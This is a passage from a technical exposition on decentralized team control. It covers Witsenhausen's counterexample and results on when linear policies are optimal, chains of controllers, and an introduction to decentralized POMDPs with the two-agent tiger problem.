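Linear policies would not fail in this problem if no memory were missing, but missing memory does not always make them fail. Başar gives other quadratic costs for which linear policies remain optimal with the same information.

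### Why Radner's theorem does not apply

For a given $x_0$, the cost $k^2u_1^2 + (x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2$ is strictly convex in the two actions, as Radner's theorem requires, but the team is not static. The second member's action is

$$u_2 = \gamma_2\big(x_0 + \gamma_1(x_0) + v\big),$$

so one policy appears inside the other, and the expected cost is not convex in the policies.

The two linear solutions show that the cost is not convex. In one, the first member keeps the fraction 0.958 of the state, and the second member's best estimate is 0.958 times its reading. In the other, both factors are 0.042. If each member averages its two policies, both use the factor 0.5. The cost is then 2.06, whereas a convex cost could not exceed 0.96 there. It is this high because removing half the state adds 0.25 and the second member then underestimates what is left by half. Even if the second member reoptimizes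 its policy, the cost is 1.11.

Witsenhausen later showed how to make such a team static by rewriting the problem so that the second member's reading is pure noise, whatever the first member does. The cost must then be multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which gives more weight to readings that fit the first member's action. Zhu and Başar use this transformation to prove that an optimal policy exists. Although the team is now static, Radner's theorem still does not apply, because the weighted cost is not convex in the first member's move. For any given reading, it approaches zero as that move becomes very large in either direction, but it is positive in between.

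Without convexity, a person-by-person optimal policy can be far from the best one. Suppose the second member multiplies its reading by $\mu$. For each $x_0$, the first member then minimizes $k^2(x_1 - x_0)^2 + (1-\mu)^2x_1^2 + \mu^2$, and the best new state is

$$x_1 = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + (1-\mu)^2}\,x_0.$$

This is linear too, and with $\mu = 0.958$ the fraction is again 0.958. Neither member can improve on the linear pair by changing its policy alone. If only the first member switches to the positions 5 and −5, the cost rises from 0.96 to 1.37, because the second member still treats its reading as a rough measurement. If only the second member answers 5 or −5, the cost rises to about 10.5. Like the two members stuck at (B, B), they have to change together to lower the cost. Witsenhausen's computer experiments suggested that the problem has a large number of stationary policies, perhaps infinitely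 many.

### How much worse linear policies can be

In the standard instance, the best linear policy has between two and three times the cost of the two-position policies. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai proved in 1999 that for other values of $k$ and $\sigma$, linear policies can be worse than nonlinear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Their nonlinear policies use many positions instead of two, and the first member rounds the state to the nearest position.

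*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) presents a version with bounded noise, for which the proof is simpler. Let the noise be uniformly distributed between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$, which keeps its variance at 1, and place the positions $2\sqrt{3}$ apart. Rounding never moves the state by more than $\sqrt{3}$, so it adds at most $3k^2$ to the objective. The noise is never large enough to make the second member choose the wrong position, so the second member's error is always zero.

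A linear team has to choose between a large error and a large effort. If the first member reduces the standard deviation of the state by less than half, the expected squared error is at least $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+4)$, which is close to 1 when $\sigma$ is large. If it reduces the standard deviation by half or more, the moves cost at least $k^2\sigma^2/4$. With $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1{,}000$, every linear policy costs at least 0.99999, while rounding costs at most 0.0003. The ratio of the best linear policy's cost to the cost of rounding is more than 3,000, and it grows without limit as $k$ falls and $\sigma$ rises.

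Gaussian noise has no upper bound, so the positions must be far enough apart to make mistakes rare. The gain still arises because rounding requires moves about the size of the noise, however widely the initial state varies.

### Is the toy problem relevant?

Long discussions of the counterexample at a symposium at MIT in November 2009 led the control theorist John Doyle to question whether such a simplified problem has much to do with real decentralized control. Grover and Sahai wrote their paper in reply. They compare the problem to sending one signal over one noisy channel, a standard exercise in information theory that is also unrealistic but whose solution guided the design of much larger communication systems.

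Doyle's first argument was that engineers can usually connect the controllers. Rotkowitz and Lall had already shown that linear policies are optimal if the links are extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. The controllers would then not need to communicate through the state. Grover and Sahai answer that no real link is perfect. They cite Martins's result that nonlinear policies that ignore an imperfect link can sometimes outperform linear policies that use it.

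For example, suppose the second member in the standard instance also receives a reading of $x_0$, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best linear policy then keeps about 69% of the state and has a cost of 0.41. Moving the state to 4 or −4 and ignoring the additional reading has a cost of only 0.365. A linear message mainly conveys the approximate size of the state, which the second member can already see from the additional reading.

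Grover and Sahai add that for a link of any finite capacity, there are cases in which signalling beats linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor. But the costs being compared can be small. If the additional reading in the standard instance had noise of standard deviation 0.1, the team could leave the state alone and keep its cost below 0.01. Doyle's advice to install a link is sound where one that good is cheap. It might not be cheap in Witsenhausen's own examples, such as space missions and air traffic, and he argued that designers should treat the links, with their delays, noise and running costs, as part of the system they control.

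Doyle's second argument concerned the assumptions of Gaussian noise and an average quadratic cost. He drew on Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, which keeps the two steps and the information but judges policies by their worst case. In the notation used here, the criterion is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{k^2u_1^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2}{(x_0/\sigma)^2 + v^2}.$$

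The ratio is the cost divided by the size of the disturbances that led to it, and the disturbances have no probability distribution. Rotkowitz proves that a linear policy minimizes the worst-case ratio for all values of $k$ and $\sigma$.

The proof uses a disturbance that no policy can handle well. When there is no disturbance, the cost must be zero or the ratio would be unbounded, so the second member must answer 0 to a reading of 0. Now let $x_0$ be 1, and let the noise cancel whatever $x_1$ the first member chooses. The second member reads 0, answers 0 and makes an error of $x_1$. The ratio then depends only on $x_1$, and Rotkowitz shows that the best linear policy's ratio, for any disturbance, is at most the smallest value this ratio can take.

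For $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, this linear policy keeps 18% of the state, and the ratio never exceeds 0.82. Moving the state to 5 or −5 does far worse by this measure. If $x_0$ is 0.01 and there is no noise, the first member still moves the state by almost 5 units, and the ratio is about 250,000. But the linear policy has an average cost of 1.37, more than three times that of moving the state to 5 or −5.

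Grover and Sahai object that dividing by the size of the disturbances makes sense only if the designer has no idea how large they will be. Engineers usually know the typical size of the disturbances. So Grover and Sahai consider the largest cost without dividing it. They limit the noise to between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ and let the initial state be any number.

Rounding again has a cost of at most $3k^2$, which is 0.12 for $k = 0.2$. Under a linear policy, the first member must leave the state unchanged, because removing any fixed fraction of it would make the cost unbounded as $x_0$ grows. The second member must then use its reading as its estimate, because scaling the reading would also produce unbounded errors. The worst squared error is therefore 3, which is 25 times the cost of rounding. The ratio is $1/k^2$ in general, so linear policies can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor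 even without Gaussian noise or averaging.

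## When linear policies are best, and what is known of Witsenhausen's optimum

Witsenhausen ended his 1968 paper by asking for which information structures linear policies are optimal, whether their failure is related to the several local minima that appear among them, and how to compute an optimum when they fail. Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu largely answered the first question in 1972, and Rotkowitz took up the second in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (2008). For Witsenhausen's own problem, the exact range in which linear policies are best became known only in October 2026.

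### Partially nested information

Information is partially nested if every member whose observation depends on another's action, directly or through other members, also knows what that other member knew. Classical information always meets this condition, but information can meet it without being classical. Suppose one operator adjusts machine A, another adjusts machine B, and an inspector then measures only machine A's output. The inspector must know what machine A's operator knew, but need not know what machine B's operator knew, because machine B's operator cannot affect the measurement.

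Ho and Chu considered teams with Gaussian randomness, a strictly convex quadratic cost, and observations that are linear in the random variables and in earlier actions. They proved that if the information is partially nested, the optimal joint policy is unique and linear.

The proof turns the team into a static one, as an example with two members shows. The first member takes a noisy reading of the initial state, $y_1 = x_0 + e$, and moves the state by $u_1 = \gamma_1(y_1)$. The second member knows $y_1$ and also sees $y_2 = x_0 + u_1 + v$. The new reading depends on the first member's action, so the team is dynamic. But the second member knows both $y_1$ and the policy $\gamma_1$, so it can work out the move and subtract it:

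$$y_2 - \gamma_1(y_1) = x_0 + v.$$

Whatever policy the first member follows, the second member's information is equivalent to $y_1$ and $x_0 + v$, neither of which depends on any action. Every joint policy of the original team therefore has a counterpart in a static team, with the same actions and the same cost. By Radner's theorem, the static team has a unique optimum, which is linear. The corresponding policies in the original team are also linear, because $\gamma_1$ is linear.

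The subtraction also removes any reason to signal. With Witsenhausen's costs, $k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$ and a standard deviation of 1 for both noises, the second member's expected squared error is $1/(1/25 + 1 + 1)$, or 0.49, however the first member moves the state. The first member should therefore not move it. In Witsenhausen's problem the second member can't do the subtraction, because it doesn't know what the first member saw.

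Rotkowitz and Lall found a condition, quadratic invariance, under which the search for the best linear policy is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one. When the only restriction is on who sees which measurement, the condition requires that if member $k$ sees measurement $i$, member $j$'s action affects that measurement, and member $j$ sees measurement $l$, then member $k$ must also see $l$. Rotkowitz later proved that, wherever both conditions are defined, quadratic invariance is equivalent to partial nesting, the condition that guarantees a linear optimum.

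Both guarantees hold for every cost of the assumed form. Without partial nesting, whether a linear policy is optimal depends on the particular cost. The equivalence is also limited to average quadratic costs. Under the worst-case ratio discussed earlier, a linear policy is optimal for Witsenhausen's problem even though its information is not nested. For another worst-case measure, Stoorvogel found an example in which one controller has all the information but linear policies are still not optimal.

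### A cost without a product of the two actions

In 1987 Bansal and Başar kept Witsenhausen's information structure and varied the cost. They proved that linear policies are optimal if the cost contains no product of the two members' actions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding $(x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2$ produces the term $-2u_1u_2$.

The product disappears if the second member has to estimate where the state started instead of where it is now. The cost is then $k^2u_1^2 + (x_0 - u_2)^2$, and the first member's only reason to move the state is to communicate. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, use the information-theoretic argument that applies here. If the moves have mean square $P$, the standard deviation of the new state is at most $\sigma + \sqrt{P}$. With noise of variance 1 on the reading, no pair of policies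 can then estimate $x_0$ with an expected squared error below

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 + (\sigma + \sqrt{P})^2}.$$

The team reaches this limit with linear policies. The first member multiplies the state by $1 + \sqrt{P}/\sigma$, and the second uses the usual linear estimate. With $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, the best factor is about 1.37, and the total cost is 0.66. Moving the state to 4 or −4 would do much worse, because the second member would learn at most the sign of $x_0$, and its squared error would average at least 9.

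### Making any such team static

Partial nesting lets a team subtract the effect of earlier actions from its observations. The reduction mentioned earlier, which Witsenhausen published in 1988, needs no nesting, because it moves that effect into the cost. For the two-step problem the new cost is

$$J = E\Big[\big(k^2u_1^2 + (x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2\big)\, e^{(x_0+u_1)y - (x_0+u_1)^2/2}\Big],$$

where $y$ is now pure noise with variance 1, and the exponential factor is the likelihood ratio between a state of $x_0 + u_1$ and a state of zero.

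Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) recount in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* that Witsenhausen's version covered only countable sets of observations and actions, and that he did not show how to construct the probabilities that make the observations independent of the actions. Later work identified the construction as a discrete-time form of Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for changing probability measures.

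Radner's theorem doesn't help with the new cost, but a static problem is still easier to differentiate. Telsang and colleagues derive two coupled integral equations that the members' policies must satisfy if neither member can gain by changing policy alone. A solution to these equations is only a candidate for the optimum. In the standard instance, all three linear solutions from the earlier calculation satisfy the equations, so the uniqueness theorem that Telsang and colleagues announce can't hold there.

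### The numerical search

Since nobody had a formula for the optimum, researchers competed to lower the cost in the standard instance, where the best linear policy has a cost of 0.96. Lee, Lau and Ho searched over staircase policies, in which the first member moves the state to one of several positions. They then tilted the steps slightly, following neural-network results by Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli. Li, Marden and Shamma achieved a lower cost with a learning algorithm based on game theory.

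| Year | Policy of the first member | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Two positions, 5 and −5 (Witsenhausen) | 0.4043 |
| 1987 | Two positions, 3.99 and −3.99 (Bansal and Başar) | 0.365 |
| 2001 | Several flat steps (Lee, Lau and Ho) | 0.1714 |
| 2001 | Several sloped steps (Lee, Lau and Ho) | 0.1673 |
| 2009 | Sloped steps from a learning algorithm (Li, Marden and Shamma) | 0.1671 |
| 2010 | Sloped steps of equal width (Grover and colleagues) | 0.1674 |

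Almost all of the cost of a two-position policy comes from moving the state. More positions allow shorter moves but lead to more mistakes by the second member. Suppose the positions are 7 units apart, at ±3.5, ±10.5 and so on, and the first member moves the state to the nearest one. The moves then cost 0.163. If the second member also picks the position nearest to its reading, it is wrong about once in 2,150 cases, usually with a squared error of 49, which adds 0.023. The total of 0.186 is about half the best two-position cost. The second member can lower the cost further by giving an intermediate answer when its reading falls between two positions.

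The slope helps for a different reason. The first member stops just short of each position, leaving 1/26 of the distance uncorrected. This lowers the penalty for moving by 0.012 and raises the squared error by only 0.006, because the reduction is roughly proportional to the slope and the added error to its square. It also brings states at the edges of neighbouring steps slightly closer together, which makes mistakes a little more common. Lee, Lau and Ho obtained a net improvement of 0.004.

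How steep the steps should be depends on $k$. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) compares two extremes. In Witsenhausen's two-position policy, the new state takes only two values, so the steps are flat. In the paper's alternative, the first member shifts every positive state down by a fixed amount and every negative state up by the same amount, so the steps have a slope of one. This policy suits a large $k$ because it uses little effort. Flat steps make estimation easier, which suits a small $k$. The sloped steps found by numerical search lie between these extremes. Grover and colleagues found that the slope lowers the cost by about 15% when $k$ is 0.63 and $\sigma$ is at least 1, compared with 2% in the standard instance. They suggested $k = 0.63$ and $\sigma = 1$ as a better benchmark.

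### How far from the optimum can these policies be?

A search that stops finding improvements does not prove that none exist. For that one needs a lower bound on the cost of every policy. Grover and colleagues start from the limit on how well the second member could estimate the initial state. Its answer can't be close to the new state if the new state is close to the initial one and the answer is far from the initial one. In root-mean-square terms, the distance from $x_0$ to the answer is at most $\sqrt{P}$ plus the distance from $x_1$ to the answer, so the expected squared error is at least

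$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma+\sqrt{P})^2}} - \sqrt{P}\right)^2$$

whenever the difference in the brackets is positive. Adding $k^2P$ and choosing the most favourable $P$ gives a bound of about 0.028 for the standard instance. By this argument alone, the best policy found could cost six times as much as the true optimum.

The bound is much too weak when $k$ is small and $\sigma$ is large, because it does not account for unusually large noise. However widely the first member spaces its positions, the noise will sometimes be large enough to cause a mistake. Grover and colleagues derive a sharper bound that accounts for this, and compare it with the best of three simple choices: moving the state to evenly spaced positions, leaving it alone, and cancelling it. They prove that the cost of the best of the three is at most 100 times the optimum for every $k$ and $\sigma$, and find numerically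 that it is less than 8 times the optimum. With $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$, for example, the best linear policy has a cost of almost 1, positions about 9.9 units apart give a cost of 0.00089, and no policy can have a cost below 0.00032.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that discrete versions of Witsenhausen's problem are NP-complete, so, as with general team problems, no fast method is known for solving them exactly. Grover and colleagues point out that the proof allows the initial state and the noise to be non-Gaussian. The Gaussian problem has only two parameters, $k$ and $\sigma$, and could in principle be easier.

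### Choosing a distribution instead of a policy

In *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2011), Wu and Verdú replaced the search over policies with a search over distributions of the new state $x_1$. If the second member answers as well as it can, its expected error depends only on this distribution, which they call $Q$. The first member should therefore produce $Q$ with the smallest possible moves. It does this by preserving order, so that a state at the 70th percentile of the initial distribution goes to the 70th percentile of $Q$. For example, if $Q$ puts half the probability on 4 and half on −4, positive states should go to 4 and negative ones to −4. Swapping the two destinations would give the second member the same information but require longer moves.

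The problem becomes

$$J^* = \min_Q\,\big\{k^2\,W(Q) + M(Q)\big\}.$$

Here $W(Q)$ is the smallest mean squared move that turns the initial distribution into $Q$, which is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. $M(Q)$ is the second member's smallest expected squared error. A linear policy corresponds to a Gaussian $Q$, and a policy with flat steps corresponds to a discrete $Q$.

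The difficulty in this form is that $W$ is convex but $M$ is concave. $M$ is concave because, if a coin flip decides which of two distributions the state comes from, a second member who doesn't know how the coin landed can't do better than one who does. The error for the mixture is therefore at least the average of the two errors. Also, among all distributions with a given variance, a Gaussian one requires the smallest moves but leaves the largest estimation error.

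Wu and Verdú prove that the optimal first policy is strictly increasing, so it never sends two different states to the same position and can't consist of flat steps. They also prove that a single analytic function, one that has a power series around every point, recovers $x_0$ from $x_1$. This rules out straight sloped steps, because an analytic function that is linear on one stretch is linear everywhere. The policies in the table are therefore approximations, although policies with enough steps can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost.

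They also show that linear policies are suboptimal for every $k$ below 0.564 if $\sigma$ is large enough. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the best linear policy's cost approaches the optimum. They leave open whether a nonlinear policy always beats the best linear one when $k$ and $\sigma$ are positive. Numerical work by McEneaney, Han and Liu, in *An Optimization Approach to the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, suggests that the optimal policy has steps for some parameters, is nearly linear for others and mixes the two in between.

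### The exact boundary

Lu and Li settled the question by finding a curve $k_c(\sigma)$ that separates the two cases. On or above the curve, the only optimal policies are linear. Below it, every optimal policy for the first member is nonlinear. For $\sigma \le 1/2$ the curve is at zero, so linear policies are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$ it is

$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2},$$

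where $q$ is the one number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $\sigma^2q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1$. Some values are:

| $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_c(\sigma)$ | 0 | 0.87 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

The curve approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. The standard instance, with $k = 0.2$ at $\sigma = 5$, lies far below it.

On or above the curve, the first member keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the state, where $\lambda$ is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

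$$k^2(1-\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda^2\sigma^2)^2}.$$

One half of the proof shows how to improve on a linear policy below the curve by changing how the team handles extremely large states. Suppose the first member keeps a fraction $\lambda$ that satisfies the equation above. When $x_0$ equals a very large number $t$, the expected cost is about $k^2(1-\lambda)t^2$. Now let the first member send every state above $t$ to $ct$, and let the second member answer $ct$ whenever its reading is close to $ct$. Almost all states above $t$ are only just above it, so the new cost in these cases is about $k^2(c-1)^2t^2$. This is an improvement if $1 < c < 1 + \sqrt{1-\lambda}$.

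The catch is that states below $t$ can also produce readings near $ct$, and the second member will now misjudge them. The change pays only if such readings are much rarer than states above $t$. Since the readings have variance $1 + \lambda^2\sigma^2$, this requires $c > \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$. A suitable $c$ exists whenever

$$\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1/\sigma^2} < 1 + \sqrt{1-\lambda}.$$

For the linear policy that keeps 95.8% of the state in the standard instance, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 1.20, so $c = 1.1$ works. If $\sigma \le 1/2$, the left side is greater than 2 and the right side less than 2, so no $c$ works for any $k$. With $\sigma$ this small, the noise alone exceeds $2t$ at least as often as the initial state exceeds $t$, so the second member can't trust an extreme reading.

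The failure of one trick does not prove that linear policies are optimal. The other half of the proof therefore compares the linear policy with every possible distribution $Q$. Write $\tau^2 = \lambda^2\sigma^2$ for the variance of the new state under the linear policy. Lu and Li show that switching to $Q$ changes the total cost by exactly

$$\left(k^2 + \frac{1}{(1+\tau^2)^2}\right)D - G.$$

$D$ is the squared Wasserstein distance between $Q$ and the Gaussian distribution that the linear policy produces. $G$ is the reduction in the second member's error, under $Q$, when it replaces the old linear estimate with the best nonlinear one. The noise blurs the fine details of $Q$, which limits how much a nonlinear estimate can help:

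$$G \le \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}}\right)^2 D.$$

If the factor multiplying $D$ in the cost change is at least as large as the factor in this bound, no distribution can do better than the linear policy. Given the equation for $\lambda$, this condition holds exactly when there is no suitable $c$, so the two halves together cover every case. The comparison also explains the limit of 2. For very large $\sigma$, a linear policy that keeps nearly all of the state has a large $\tau$, and the requirement becomes $k^2 \ge 4$.

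The theorem shows that when $\sigma^2 = 10$, linear policies are optimal once $k$ reaches about 1.95. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who concluded from simulations that linear policies are suboptimal for every $k$ at that value of $\sigma^2$. Simulations are unreliable near the curve because improvements may come only from very rare states. Lu and Li searched numerically for policies better than linear ones at 192 pairs of parameters. They found none at the 86 points above the curve, and found them at only 39 of the 106 points below it.

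### Why the nonlinear optimum has no simple formula

Below the curve, Lu and Li prove that the first member's optimal policy is not "tame", a term from a branch of logic and geometry that studies functions without endless oscillation. A tame function belongs to a system in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials, roots and exponentials are tame, and so is any function made by joining finitely many such pieces. The sine function on the whole real line is not tame, because it crosses zero infinitely often.

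The proof uses the ratio $x_1/x_0$ for very large states, which is bounded under an optimal policy. If the policy were tame, the ratio would eventually only rise or only fall, and so approach a limit. But the argument about extreme states rules out any limit below the curve. The ratio must therefore keep moving between a lower and a higher level as $x_0$ gets farther from zero in either direction.

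That excludes any finite set of steps followed by a straight line. It also excludes an endless staircase with steps of equal width, because the staircase's ratio settles at 1, even though such a staircase is not tame either. In the optimum, the irregularities must grow in proportion to the state.

None of this gives a formula for the optimum or its cost, or shows that simple policies are appreciably worse. The result concerns exact equality, and Wu and Verdú's work implies that staircases can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. In the standard instance, the initial state is more than 20 units from zero in only about six cases in 100,000, so the policy's behavior that far out hardly affects the average cost. Lu and Li expect that numerical approximation may remain the most practical approach below the curve.

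### Longer chains of controllers

Zhu and Başar's problems with chains of controllers become much harder when no controller receives earlier observations. The first controller observes the initial state exactly, but each later one has only a noisy observation of the state its predecessor left. A controller in the middle therefore has to interpret a signal and pass one on with the same action. As before, the team's objective penalizes only the final state and every action except the last.

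Zhu and Başar restrict all controllers except the last to linear policies. If controller $i$ removes a fraction $a_i$ of its reading from the state, the variance of the state changes from $P_{i-1}$ to

$$P_i = (1-a_i)^2P_{i-1} + a_i^2R_{i-1},$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the variance of the noise in that reading. The second term appears because a controller that acts on a noisy reading adds some of the noise to the state. Everything stays Gaussian with mean zero, so this one variance summarizes all that has happened so far. The designer can find the best fractions by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last controller with the variance as the only quantity to track. With nonlinear policies the whole shape of the distribution would matter.

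The calculation is simple, but it can have several local minima. For three controllers with $\sigma = 5$, noise of variance 1 and $k = 0.2$ for both paid moves, Zhu and Başar found three:

| Linear policy | First controller removes | Second controller removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 95% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.958 |
| Relay | 49% of the state | 75% of its reading | 0.901 |
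| Defer | 5% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.958 |

Doing nothing until the last step has a cost of 0.962, so only sharing the work between the first two controllers brings a noticeable gain. That gain is sensitive to both the initial variance and the variance of the first noise. Relaying is the best of the three only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Cancelling is best below this range and deferring is best above it, and the best fractions jump at each end. Doubling the variance of the first noise raises the cost of relaying to 0.999, which is higher than the cost of doing nothing. As the initial variance grows without limit, the advantage of any linear signalling over doing nothing disappears, however long the chain.

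Nonlinear policies do much better in the same example. If the second controller leaves the state unchanged, the chain reduces to Witsenhausen's original problem, where the two-position policy has a cost of 0.365 and the best sloped steps have a cost of 0.167. It is unknown whether a second controller that actively passes on a nonlinear signal could lower the cost further. The only lower bound Zhu and Başar give is zero, the cost of the same chain with classical information.

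## Decentralized POMDPs, in which agents act repeatedly on separate observations

Witsenhausen's two members and the controllers in Zhu and Başar's chains each act once. Robots that share a building act repeatedly and make new observations between actions. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes two robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but both are needed to carry a large one. Each robot senses its own battery level and only the bins near it. Constant radio contact would waste energy and could overload the office network.

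Computer scientists model such teams as decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. There are finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, so a computer could in principle try every joint policy and pick the best. The question is whether any method can find it much faster.

### From one decision-maker to a team

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a single decision-maker who always sees the state. At each of $h$ steps, it takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and earns a reward $R(s,a)$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The number of steps $h$ is the horizon. To maximize the expected total reward, the decision-maker can start from $V_h = 0$ and work backwards:

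$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker does not see the state. After each action it gets an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o \mid a,s')$ if the new state is $s'$. It remembers everything it has done and observed, and can condense this history into a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step:

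$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

If two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both, so the best policy needs only the belief and the number of steps left.

A Dec-POMDP extends this model to a team. It consists of:

- $n$ members, which this literature calls agents
- a finite set of states, with a probability $b_0(s)$ that the process starts in state $s$
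- a finite set of actions for each member, which together make up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$
- the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each new state, given the old state and the joint action
- a finite set of observations for each member, and the probability $O(o \mid a,s')$ of each joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$
- one reward $R(s,a)$ for the whole team
- a horizon $h$.

Member $i$ sees only its own part of the joint observation. Its policy maps everything it has observed so far to an action, $a_{i,t} = \gamma_i(o_{i,1}, \dots, o_{i,t})$. The policy does not have to list the member's own past actions, because a member that never randomizes can reconstruct them, and some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. The team wants the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

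$$J(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Members see the rewards, which could reveal the state, only if the model includes them among the observations. The model has no separate channel for messages, but members can still communicate through the state, as Witsenhausen's members do, for example if one can mark a blackboard that another can see.

Each agent remembers its own history but doesn't see the others', so the team's information is nonclassical. An agent can't use the formula for updating beliefs, which requires the joint action and the joint observation. A belief about the state wouldn't be enough anyway, because the agent also has to predict what the others will do. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, point out that each agent has to consider what the other may have observed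 while the other does the same.

### Two agents and a tiger

A small example in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, by Nair, Tambe and colleagues, has become a standard test problem. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen.

If both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure return to random positions, and the next sound each agent hears is pure noise. An agent that was listening has no way to notice that its partner opened a door. The rewards are:

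| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents have listened twice and the first has heard the tiger on the left both times. Its belief that the tiger is on the left is

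$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97.$$

This does not tell the agent what its partner has heard. Even if the tiger is on the left, the partner hears it there twice with a probability of only 0.72. Taking into account the small chance that the tiger is on the right, the first agent should expect the following:

| What the partner heard | Probability | Partner's belief that the tiger is on the left |
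|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.701 | 0.97 |
| Once on each side | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| Right twice | 0.044 | 0.03 |

So when one agent is 97% sure, there is a 30% chance that the other is undecided or equally sure of the opposite.

In the best three-step policy, according to Oliehoek and Amato, both agents listen twice. An agent that heard the same side both times then opens the opposite door, and an agent that heard each side once listens again. For an agent that heard left twice, opening the right door at the last step has an expected reward of 11.1, compared with 3.7 for listening again. If it knew that its partner had also heard left twice, the expected reward for opening that door would be 19.9.

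The last step can turn out in six ways:

| What the agents heard | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both heard the correct side twice | 0.522 | 20 |
| One heard the correct side twice, the other a mixed pair | 0.368 | 9 |
| Both heard a mixed pair | 0.065 | −2 |
| One heard the correct side twice, the other the wrong side twice | 0.033 | −100 |
| One heard the wrong side twice, the other a mixed pair | 0.011 | −101 |
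| Both heard the wrong side twice | 0.001 | −50 |

The average is 9.19. Listening twice costs 4, so the team can expect a total of 5.19.

A centralized controller who heard all the sounds and chose both actions would do much better. Its expected total is an upper bound on the team's, which Oliehoek and Spaan (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, use to guide the search for good joint policies. The best expected totals are:

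| Steps | Team | Centralized controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −4.00 | 10.82 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.02 |

The gap is widest with two steps. After listening once, each agent has heard one sound, and the two sounds agree 74.5% of the time. The controller opens a door in those cases and otherwise listens again. The agents can't tell whether their sounds agree. If each relied on its own sound, they would open different doors 25.5% of the time, for a reward of −100 each time, and the average reward for that step would be −12.2. Their best choice is to listen again, so they gain nothing from what they have heard.

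With more steps, an agent can't interpret a sound without knowing its partner's policy. Suppose the agents follow the three-step policy and then hear another sound. An agent that heard a mixed pair, and therefore listened at the third step, now hears the tiger on the left. If its partner also listened at that step, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left should rise from 0.5 to 0.85. But there is a 0.745 probability that the partner opened a door, which would make the sound noise, so the correct belief is only 0.59.

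### How many policies there are

For a single step, a policy in the tiger problem is one of three actions. A longer policy consists of a first action and, for each of the two possible sounds, a policy for the remaining steps. If there are $N_h$ policies for $h$ steps, there are therefore $N_{h+1} = 3N_h^2$ for one step more:

| Steps | Policies for one agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
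| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 6 | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{60}$ |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies per second would take more than six years to evaluate all the joint policies for four steps. In general, a member with $A$ actions and $W \ge 2$ possible observations has $A^{(W^h-1)/(W-1)}$ deterministic policies for $h$ steps, a number that grows doubly exponentially with $h$. Oliehoek and Amato also count about $7 \times 10^{187}$ joint policies for four steps in a problem where two robots, each with four actions and five possible observations, push boxes.

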